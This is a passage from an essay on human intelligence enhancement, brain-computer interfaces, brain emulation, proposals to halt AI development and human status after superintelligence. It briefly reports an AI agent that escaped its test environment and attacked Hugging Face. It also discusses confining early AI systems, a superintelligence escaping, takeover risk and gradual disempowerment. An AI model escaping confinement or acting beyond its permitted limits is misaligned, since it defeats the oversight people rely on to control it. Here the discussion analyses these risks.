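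All these trials recruit people with paralysis or severe speech loss, so they could not show that an implant raises a healthy person's ability. Brain interfaces that need no surgery are easier to compare with normal performance, and so far they do badly. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the same people managed less than 0.5 bits per second with the interface and about 5 to 6 with the mouse.

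### What Neuralink and its rivals plan next

Neuralink has now put its brain implant in more than 30 people. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin its first pivotal trial, the stage that can support a later application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). The company is also running a speech trial. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives its target as 140 words per minute, which is ordinary conversational speed, or about 12 bits per second.

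The decoders are improving quickly. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a decoding model from one participant to another with 99 percent of its internal settings unchanged, and that the model outperformed the second person's existing decoder. This suggests that different people's movement signals have a lot in common, which should shorten the training each new user needs.

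One participant has used his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), the company has not published figures for speed or accuracy. Giving commands this way could be very useful for someone who cannot type or speak, but Grok is just as capable when someone types the same command, so this is not a merger of minds.

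A few companies aim more openly at enhancement. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with the stated aim of bridging biological and artificial intelligence. It said it would try to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and send signals by ultrasound, so that nothing would have to go into the brain tissue. At launch, this was a research plan with no results in people.

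Paradromics, which makes a competing implant, advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second. That figure measures how fast its device collected information in a benchmark test. It doesn't show that anyone could decide what to say at that rate.

### Is the connection too slow, or is the mind?

Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how fast people can take in or act on information in many activities, and found a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. They think Musk is mistaken to blame slow fingers for what he calls people's "bandwidth problem" with computers.

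Their most telling example is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one world-record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and solved it in about 7 seconds. Studying took nearly as long as solving, which suggests that slow hands were not the main limit.

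Ten bits per second is a very rough figure. Their table gives about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But even 50 is tiny compared with the capacity of the optic nerve, which they estimate at up to 100 million bits per second.

On these figures, Vinge's simple link of 100 bits per second would carry several times what a fluent speaker needs. The optic nerve could carry about a hundred times more than the million bits per second he supposed, though reading speed limits how much this helps. The nerve could in principle transmit a book of a million characters, or about a million bits, in a hundredth of a second, but reading it at 40 bits per second takes about seven hours.

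Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to get around.

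The most detailed reply is *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in the answer. He accepts the low rate but argues that implants still need to record a great deal of data. A car's number plate contains only a few characters, yet a camera with eight pixels could not read it. Similarly, a decoder may need very detailed recordings to recover one slow decision.

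He also argues that people want more from their bodies than the ability to send commands. He imagines a game in which a player sees pictures and throws a ball into the left basket for a cat or the right basket for a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could play by having a computer announce "cat" and answering "left", but hardly anyone would enjoy it. Both arguments are good reasons to build better implants, especially for people who want to see or move again, but they don't imply that the user would think faster.

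Jiang separates three quantities that are often all called "bandwidth": how much the device records, how much a computer can decode from the recording, and how much the person can confirm is what they mean. A future implant might detect five words that someone is considering. Sending all five would raise the data rate, but the person meant to say only one.

People might also send more information by using two channels at once. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, decoded speech and gestures together in two people with paralysis. One of them used ten phrases and ten gestures, so a combination could convey up to 6.6 bits, twice as much as a phrase alone. Because the participants followed on-screen prompts for which phrase and gesture to attempt, the experiment tested whether a computer could separate the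 signals but not whether people can make two decisions at once.

Zheng and Meister's estimate measures behaviour better than it measures thought. They count only distinctions that show up in what a person does or remembers, so they would miss a rich stream of thought that affected neither. Jiang treats the size of any such stream as an open empirical question. If it exists, an implant might one day give people access to more of their own thinking.

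### Why bandwidth does not supply reasoning

A bit rate measures how quickly someone can select an answer, regardless of the answer's quality. In a typical chess position a player has about 30 legal moves, so a move conveys roughly five bits whether a beginner or a grandmaster chooses it.

Suppose a mathematician spends three years finding a proof that takes 10,000 characters to write down. At 10 bits per second, she can type it in about 17 minutes. An infinitely fast connection to the computer would save her only those 17 minutes of the three years. The connection might help more if she were consulting a computer at every step, but then its speed would matter less than what the computer could work out for her.

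Kurzweil's plan to connect the brain to virtual neurons in the cloud is meant to solve this problem by having the extra neurons do some of the thinking. The limit of 10 bits per second doesn't refute the plan, because signals between biological and virtual neurons would be internal to the enlarged mind, and parts of a brain can exchange information far faster than the whole person can act on it.

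The amount of data would not be an obstacle either. Zheng and Meister estimate that an average neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. A link to 100 million neurons, about one in a thousand of the brain's total, would therefore carry about a gigabit per second, which a good home internet connection can handle.

The physical connection is much harder. If each of those neurons needed its own contact, the link would need about 400,000 times as many contacts as Harrell has electrodes. Kurzweil therefore relies on molecule-sized robots that would travel through the capillaries, but nobody has built them. A shared neocortex would also have to write signals to neurons as precisely as it reads them, and today's speech implants only read.

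The contacts would also need the right signals. Vinge warned that just putting a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain would not work. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's skill to another person. The copied pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, which all differ from the pianist's. He leaves aside whether a device could write in facts or abstract ideas. Virtual neurons might avoid the copying problem by learning together with the brain, but the brain would still need time to learn to use them.

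Jiang also points to evidence that the brain's timing is hard to change. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume during evolution, yet their main rhythms have stayed much the same, possibly because these rhythms have to match the speed of muscles. Virtual neurons running millions of times faster than biological ones would spend nearly all their time waiting for them. The virtual neurons could use that time to reason by themselves and send back a conclusion, but the person would then be much like someone who asks an AI a question and reads the answer.

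Kurzweil's link is therefore conceivable, but the current trials are weak evidence that it will arrive in the 2030s, as he predicts. They show that computers can decode intended movements very well. They have not tested whether an adult brain can use artificial neurons to think.

### How far brain emulation has come

Emulation would run all of the neurons on a computer, which would avoid the problem of joining slow neurons to fast ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included.

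An emulation requires a map of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome, and a model of what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Researchers usually make the map by cutting preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing the connections with software. They have finished this for small animals, but only for tiny pieces of larger brains:

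| Animal | Largest connectome of this kind by 2025 | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Whole nervous system | 302 neurons |
| Adult fruit fly | Whole brain | 140,000 neurons, 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 200,000 cells, 500 million synapses |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex | 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses |

In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the emulation report, and his colleagues published a simulation of the fruit fly's brain based on its connectome. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help start feeding. This was impressive because they treated every neuron as the same simple unit. But the model was still far from a full emulation of a fly. It reproduced some of a fly's reflexes but did not learn, and it left out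 hormones, the shapes of the neurons and much of the brain's spontaneous activity.

In the mouse project, researchers also recorded neural activity, which a wiring map doesn't show. Before slicing the tissue, they recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched films. They could then compare the neurons' connections with their activity, and they trained an artificial neural network to predict the responses to new films. This was not yet an emulation either, because a network can make good predictions without working the way the tissue does.

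A human brain has around 10^14 synapses, about two million times as many as the fly's. Zheng and Meister calculate that storing the strength of each one would take only about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Measuring those strengths is the difficult part. The images of the cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so at that rate its images would take up over a billion terabytes.

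Even with a complete map of a brain's connections, researchers would still have to work out the strength of each synapse from its appearance, how that strength changes as the person learns, and how chemical signals alter whole regions. Present methods of mapping every connection require a dead brain, in which researchers can no longer record the activity of individual neurons.

An accurate emulation would start out as intelligent as the original person. Engineers could then run it faster or experiment on copies, as Chalmers suggested, so emulation might eventually be a better route to superhuman intelligence than implants. Whether the emulation would be the same person is a separate question. But researchers have not yet produced a convincing emulation of a fly, while machine learning is already close to or beyond human ability in many fields.

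### What happened to human-computer chess teams

External tools need no surgery or map of the brain. In 1993, Vinge proposed that teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He noted that programs could already beat almost everyone, and wanted to know whether a person could use that power to get "something even better".

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, played Veselin Topalov in 1998 in the first well-known match in which both players used computers. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed most of his advantage, perhaps because both players could now avoid tactical mistakes.

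In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they were better at deciding which positions their programs should examine more deeply and which program to trust. The computers amplified the players' ability, and this depended on a skill other than playing chess.

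Then the programs improved until people had little left to correct. In correspondence chess, which allows computer help, top-level games now nearly always end in draws. A careful person may still choose an interesting opening or notice that a program's evaluation of a blocked position is wrong. But a grandmaster who overrules a modern program in an ordinary position will usually choose a worse move.

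Human help stops improving a machine's results while the person can still answer some questions the machine gets wrong. Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 63 questions, only the machine on 27, and only the person on 7. If the person always knew which answer to trust, the two together would get 97. If the person guessed, they would average 80, which is worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine's score, the person would have to choose correctly in more than 27 of the 34 cases where only one of them is right, or about 80 percent of the time.

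### Do people still improve on AI systems?

Experiments with AI have followed a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. They tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text. Most of the systems tested were far weaker than today's, so the average is now mainly of historical interest, but the reason for the losses probably still applies.

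An experiment from the same year shows how this happens. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had help from OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors who had GPT-4 mostly failed to make use of its diagnostic ability.

People can also misjudge whether a tool is helping them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions that they have become more capable.

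In August 2026, people still supervised even the AI research that Claude led at Anthropic, which suggests that they added something, if only by choosing goals and catching errors. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a company may keep people involved for safety even where they no longer improve the result. A proper test would give the same research problems to people working with a leading AI system and to the system alone.

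The user could also be called superhuman under the idea of the extended mind. Chalmers and Clark argue that a notebook can count as part of someone's memory if the person always has it to hand, can consult it easily and automatically trusts its contents. If an AI system met the same conditions, its abilities would arguably belong to the user, who would then be superhuman in any field where the system was.

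The trust condition creates a problem for AI systems that hardly arises with a notebook. The owner of a notebook wrote the entries and accepted them at the time, whereas an AI system produces conclusions the user has never considered. A user who checks those conclusions doesn't trust the system automatically, so on this account it remains a tool. A user who accepts them without checking may have an extended mind, but would add no more to the answers than a chess player who copies every move from a program adds to the game.

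## Should people be enhanced before superintelligent machines are built?

Chalmers has argued for enhancing people before anyone builds superintelligent machines, as have Yudkowsky and his fellow AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Chalmers argues that enhanced people would be the first stage of the intelligence explosion and would carry human values into it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want enhanced researchers to work out how to build a safe superintelligence while governments hold AI development back.

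### Chalmers's case for human-based AI

Chalmers uses "human-based AI" for systems that are extended or emulated humans. The first of his maxims for handling the singularity is "Human-based AI first (if possible)". His reasoning comes to this:

1. Once superintelligent systems exist, what happens will depend largely on what they value.
2. Their values will depend partly on the values of the systems that created them.
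3. Extended and emulated humans will probably have the same basic values as the people they came from.
4. Systems that people design from scratch may not have those values.

Therefore, starting with human-based AI makes it more likely that the future will fit human values.

This is an argument from human self-interest. Chalmers finds the moral case less clear, because someone might think it better to create an objectively better species. He claims only that people understand the faults in human values, not that those values are especially good.

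The values would also have to last until AI++. Chalmers mentions a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. Values could also be lost by accident. If each of 49 generations had a 1 percent chance of losing a particular value that people care about, that value would have about a 61 percent chance of reaching the last generation. A series that began with a well-designed machine would run the same risk, so human-based AI has an advantage only at the start.

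How much that advantage is worth depends on an old philosophical dispute. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case a superintelligent machine might turn out well whoever designed it. Chalmers leans towards Hume, while Yudkowsky started out closer to Kant. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to AI safety around 2003. But if greater intelligence doesn't improve a machine's values, making people more intelligent may not improve their values either.

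### Halting AI and enhancing the researchers

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how enhancement could help in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has six premises:

1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
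2. Nobody would get a second attempt, so a solution has to work the first time.
3. Today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and could not reliably recognise one.
4. An AI able to solve the problem would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
5. People somewhat more intelligent than the best scientists so far might solve it, and would still have ordinary human motives.
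6. Governments can stop AI development for long enough.

Therefore, governments should halt AI development, and enhanced researchers should work on alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept mistaking false insights for real ones. They think better judgement is possible because Einstein worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before clocks on satellites showed its effects. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting success from ideas that don't work.

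A commenter on MIRI's announcement drew a different lesson from Einstein, which was that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and he made rapid progress by starting from different assumptions. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, which is too few to show that unenhanced people can't solve it. This is a good objection. Einstein was not enhanced, so his example supports having more people of his ability at least as much as having people of greater ability.

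Yudkowsky and Soares care more about the halt than about enhancement. They say that enhancement can't work as a plan while AI development continues, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and would lose a race against AI companies. They call enhancement the most promising of several options, though very uncertain, and invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway. They don't want the halt to be permanent, since MIRI considers it a tragedy if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* criticizes their book for not conveying this.

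### Could a halt last long enough?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt of "potentially decades". The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs of more than 10^24 operations, tracks AI chips and restricts research into better algorithms.

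Restricting research is controversial, but a long halt would probably fail without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for 20 years, it would fall about 3.5 billionfold, and a home computer could do what now takes a data centre.

Vinge argued that bans could not work, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. But Vinge was writing about automation in general, whereas leading AI systems need thousands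 of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could locate and count.

The task has become harder since Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. They wanted AI development to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so that point may be close. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a smaller first step, an "off switch" that would let governments monitor and restrict AI later.

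### Would enhanced people be safer than machines?

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer path to the singularity, but could not convince himself. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than "one based on fang and talon".

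Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic about people, whom they call "pre-aligned". They argue that the most intelligent humans have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and that modest enhancement would leave the brain's architecture and emotions much as they are. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and having them work in well-designed institutions. Choosing people for their altruism is possible only with methods that work on adults, because nobody can observe an embryo's character.

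Vinge's worry about an elite is more convincing than his hope for machines. A machine without competitive instincts might lack concern for people too. Chalmers points out that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Today's leading AI systems also learn from human writing, so they are not really built from scratch.

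Enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen, who favours enhancement, includes this among the objections he collected in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" for existential risk, here the risk that AI wipes out humanity.) He compares it to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

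The danger grows with the size of the enhancement. A commenter on MIRI's announcement warned that even the nicest person, enhanced to superintelligence and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident. Another suggested uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly, so that none gained too much power over the rest. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) considers a successor species with IQs of perhaps 300 or more and concludes that aligning it seems harder than aligning AI.

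Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop far short of that, but the researchers they enhance would still have to be intelligent enough to solve a problem nobody has solved yet, and similar enough to ordinary people that their motives remain predictable. Nobody knows whether any level of enhancement meets both conditions.

### Would enhancement speed up the wrong research?

People with enhanced intelligence might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen notes that money, status and interesting puzzles already attract clever people to AI research. He suggests that the field gains from more researchers who are merely quite clever, because they can easily divide up the work. Alignment research is harder to divide and may benefit mainly from extremely intelligent people.

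Even if enhancement helped both kinds of research equally, that would not be enough. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 20 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AI would arrive in 5 years and the solution in 10. For the solution to come first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as AI research. Halting AI research while alignment research continues avoids this problem, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares insist on a halt.

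In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen had argued that enhancement would reduce the risk overall. A good outcome requires more new ideas than a disaster does, so extra intelligence should help safety more. More intelligent researchers might also see the danger for themselves, and their warnings would be harder to dismiss. If enhanced people were already curing diseases, there would also be less reason to gamble on AI.

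He adds what philosophers call a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. So a higher level would probably be safer. But in his later essay he suggests that the present level might be special because laws and institutions have adapted to it, and a sudden change could disrupt them.

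A commenter on that essay pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are working to reduce the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement also requires other rare traits, and that a higher IQ helps people who have them. That is plausible, but it means that many enhanced people would not contribute to safety, and some would probably work on making AI more powerful.

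### Who would get the enhancement?

Unequal access to enhancement would make Vinge's elite more likely. Benson-Tilsen argues that a technology that makes everyone more capable helps the majority restrain a reckless minority, but the same technology could help that minority escape control if only a few people had it. He therefore assumes that enhancement would be open to all. He thinks reserving it for morally good people would be largely impractical and ethically fraught.

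Open access to enhancement conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a "crack team" of supergeniuses who start out visibly altruistic, because nobody can select for altruism if anyone can be enhanced. Truthdig's charge of eugenics also fits open access less well, since letting an institution decide whom to enhance is closer to historical eugenics than letting people decide for themselves. Even with open access, the first people to benefit might form a close-knit group with a long head start.

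### The timing problem

Children whose parents select them as embryos today could begin research in the late 2040s at the earliest. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimated the delay at 20 to 25 years. Embryo selection would currently add only a few IQ points, and stronger genetic methods are not ready. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that several hundred million dollars could make the stronger methods technically possible in five to ten years. Another guessed that useful results would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would first have to grow up without serious problems.

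The table shows how long a halt would have to last if it began in 2027 and enhanced researchers then needed 10 to 20 years to solve alignment. The dates are illustrative.

| Method | Researchers begin | Alignment solved | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult method that takes ten years to develop | 2037 | 2047–2057 | 20–30 years |
| Today's embryo selection | 2047–2052 | 2057–2072 | 30–45 years |
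| Stronger genetic methods, ready in five to ten years | 2052–2062 | 2062–2082 | 35–55 years |

Methods for enhancing adults look fastest, but in his *FAQ* on timing, Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would be ready so soon without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from the many people already alive, whereas researchers testing an adult treatment might wait a year for a single result. They also have no good way to test in animals whether a treatment would raise human intelligence.

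He concedes that genetic enhancement will be "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards. He doubts AGI will arrive that soon, because current systems seem to owe most of their abilities to imitating human work. That claim has become harder to believe now that AI systems are solving open mathematical problems, whose answers nobody had written down for them to imitate.

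Benson-Tilsen also calculates what enhancement would be worth if AGI might come soon. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year and would kill everyone. If enhanced people made the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, humanity's chance of survival would rise by 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, the gain is about 1 point, and with 20 percent it is about a hundredth of a point. These figures assume that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. On these figures, a halt would make enhancement more valuable, because it would lower the yearly chance of AGI.

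Someone who expects superhuman AI around 2030, as Kurzweil does, can therefore support enhancing people first only if they believe AI development can be halted worldwide for at least 20 years, and probably for more than 35 if methods for enhancing adults fail. Anyone who supports it without a halt has to believe that superhuman AI is still decades away. In either case, Yudkowsky and Soares's plan also requires enhancement to make people smarter than the best minds so far. Probably only the untried methods, with projected gains of around 50 IQ points, could do that.

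### Building the AI first

In Kurzweil's order, superhuman AI comes before brain interfaces. This requires no halt to AI development, and AI could speed up the slow biological research that enhancement depends on. Chalmers also thinks enhancement could come after AI+, perhaps because the AI systems are designed to value it.

But Kurzweil's order assumes that unenhanced people can control machines more intelligent than themselves until the interfaces are ready. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't do this. Even the agent that attacked Hugging Face, which was far from superintelligent, had escaped from its test environment.

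People would also have to trust the interface. A device that can write signals into the neocortex might change what its user wants, and a user whose judgement it had altered might sincerely report that everything was fine. If people can't check whether an AI's proposal for alignment is safe, they probably can't check its design for such a device either.

If human-based AI can't come first, Chalmers advises giving machines human-friendly values, going slowly and keeping early systems in virtual worlds. He thinks that this confinement might work for a while with AI+, but that a superintelligent system that tried to escape would almost certainly succeed. Kurzweil's order would therefore be safer if the AI that designed the interfaces were only slightly superhuman, or superhuman only in biology. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI carefully limited to biotechnology might speed up enhancement.

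A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* would use a weak superintelligence to help develop brain emulation, but only in a well-coordinated world without conflict between great powers. Waiting for more capable AI before stopping AI development would speed up enhancement research but also increase the risk of stopping too late.

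## Would enhanced humans be part of a society after the singularity?

After the singularity, enhanced people could be full members of society only if their enhancement let them keep up with superintelligent systems. Someone who had gained seven IQ points from embryo selection would be in practically the same position as an unenhanced person. Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

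### Extinction and isolation

Chalmers rejects extinction as an outcome simply out of self-interest. Even an AI that was not hostile could cause it. If an AI valued humans only in the way it valued all conscious or intelligent life, he thinks their chances of survival would be "at best unclear". It might decide, for example, that the energy supporting one person would do more good running a thousand digital minds.

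In isolation, people survive but have little or no contact with the superintelligent systems. The systems might keep to a virtual world of their own, or people might retreat into one. Chalmers expects many people to find this unattractive because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Some communities, such as the Amish, already choose something similar, but they can do so because the larger society leaves them alone and protects them.

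Isolation might also happen without anyone choosing it. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) summarises AI researcher Marcus Hutter's suggestion that the outside world would seem to slow drastically for minds inside a singularity. People outside might not notice the singularity at all, partly because perfectly compressed messages look just like random noise.

### What could people share with much faster minds?

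Inferiority means living in the same world as the superintelligent systems and dealing with them, but not as equals. Chalmers suspects this may be unworkable because the systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. He also thinks it could make human lives much less significant. He would find it more appealing if the systems valued human happiness above everything else, but would still much rather be their peer.

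Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the people outside, lives through a year in about 32 seconds of their time. Even at a thousand times human speed, ordinary dealings with people would involve very long waits:

| Human activity | Wait for a mind 1,000 times faster | Wait for a mind 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question (5 seconds) | 1.4 hours | 58 days |
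| Holding a meeting (1 hour) | 42 days | 114 years |
| Studying a contract (1 week) | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| Serving a term in office (4 years) | 4,000 years | 4 million years |

Working together would be very difficult if the two sides had to take turns. A person could set a goal at the start and judge the result at the end, but most of the decisions would come in between.

Conversation would be easier, because a fast mind could do something else while it waited, or slow itself down. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulated brain's speed roughly halves its computing cost but leaves its memory cost the same, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main expense. A fast society could therefore cheaply run a few slow representatives to talk to people. But during an hour's conversation, colleagues running a thousand times faster than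 the representative would live through six weeks, and they might no longer want what the representative had agreed to.

A law against killing people could protect them from much faster minds, but people could hardly take part in revising it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Awret reports that Hanson suggested binding contracts that would guarantee humanity's continued existence and require superintelligent systems to upload people. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful system with very different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

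### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson answers the comparison with ants by arguing that machines might need the same laws as humans. Hanson (2016) develops this idea in *The Age of Em*, which describes a world dominated by brain emulations, or "ems". A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human. He assumes that ems arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. This now looks unlikely, since AI systems already do much of the work in AI research and nobody has convincingly emulated a fly. But his reasoning about wages requires only that workers of human ability are cheap to copy.

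If running one em costs a dollar an hour and its work is worth five dollars, it is profitable to keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down close to a dollar. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Humans could not live on that. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that all of them would have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and quickly get richer, because they would own much of the capital in an economy that doubles every few weeks. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Anyone who kept a constant share of it would be 4,000 times richer, but this growth would not enrich people who started with no share.

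In Hanson's scenario, people outside the em society live better than most of its members. Ems do the work and run the society for near-subsistence wages, though they need not go hungry or get sick, and their virtual surroundings can be luxurious. Most ems are copies that exist for only a few hours to finish a task. Most are also copies of the few hundred most productive humans, so an average person would need more than being uploaded to get a job.

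On Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees with Hanson that humans would live well above subsistence from their land, capital and robots. But in a later exchange there (Econlib, 2016), he complained that the book contains "vanishingly little" about the lives of biological humans. The position of these humans deserves more attention because it depends on whether the ems would let them keep their property.

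In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares these humans to today's retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because this would threaten institutions that the workers also rely on. Ems would have another reason for restraint, since they too eventually retire, to slower speeds. But the em era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. A retired human's property rights would have to survive that whole period, and hardly any human legal system has lasted so long. Hanson himself says that the instability of em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

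Sharing political power would be harder than sharing property law. Giving every em one vote would work badly, presumably because an em could gain votes by copying itself. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible among ems. If the same rule applied to humans, an em running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand times as many votes as a person, so about eight million such ems could outvote everyone alive today.

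Hanson presents this as a likely scenario if emulations come first, and says he does not advocate it. He advises people to make sure they have assets or insurance to support them in such a world, and to consider teaching their children to be willing to "emigrate" to it.

Newer AI forecasts make similar claims about wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* calls it highly plausible that human wages will eventually fall below what people need to live on, because fixed resources such as land and energy will limit production. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that wages may collapse but expect most people to become vastly better off, since wages are only one source of income. They founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument works for people who own investments, but everyone else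 would depend on governments or owners being willing to share.

### Losing influence without a conflict

That willingness may not last, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI systems never rebelled or coordinated against them. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
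2. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people with better or cheaper AI.
3. Once the systems no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them.
4. Loss of influence in one area weakens people's position in the others.

In the United States, wages have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Governments likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same, and it could also use AI to prevent protests.

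The state could distribute the wealth that AI creates, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" because redistribution would protect people from a badly functioning economy by making them more vulnerable to a badly functioning state.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as they were or get richer, but they control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Hanson's comfortable retirees would be relatively disempowered, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would stay comfortable. In 1993, Vinge quoted Eric Drexler's similar remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology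 might decide they no longer needed citizens.

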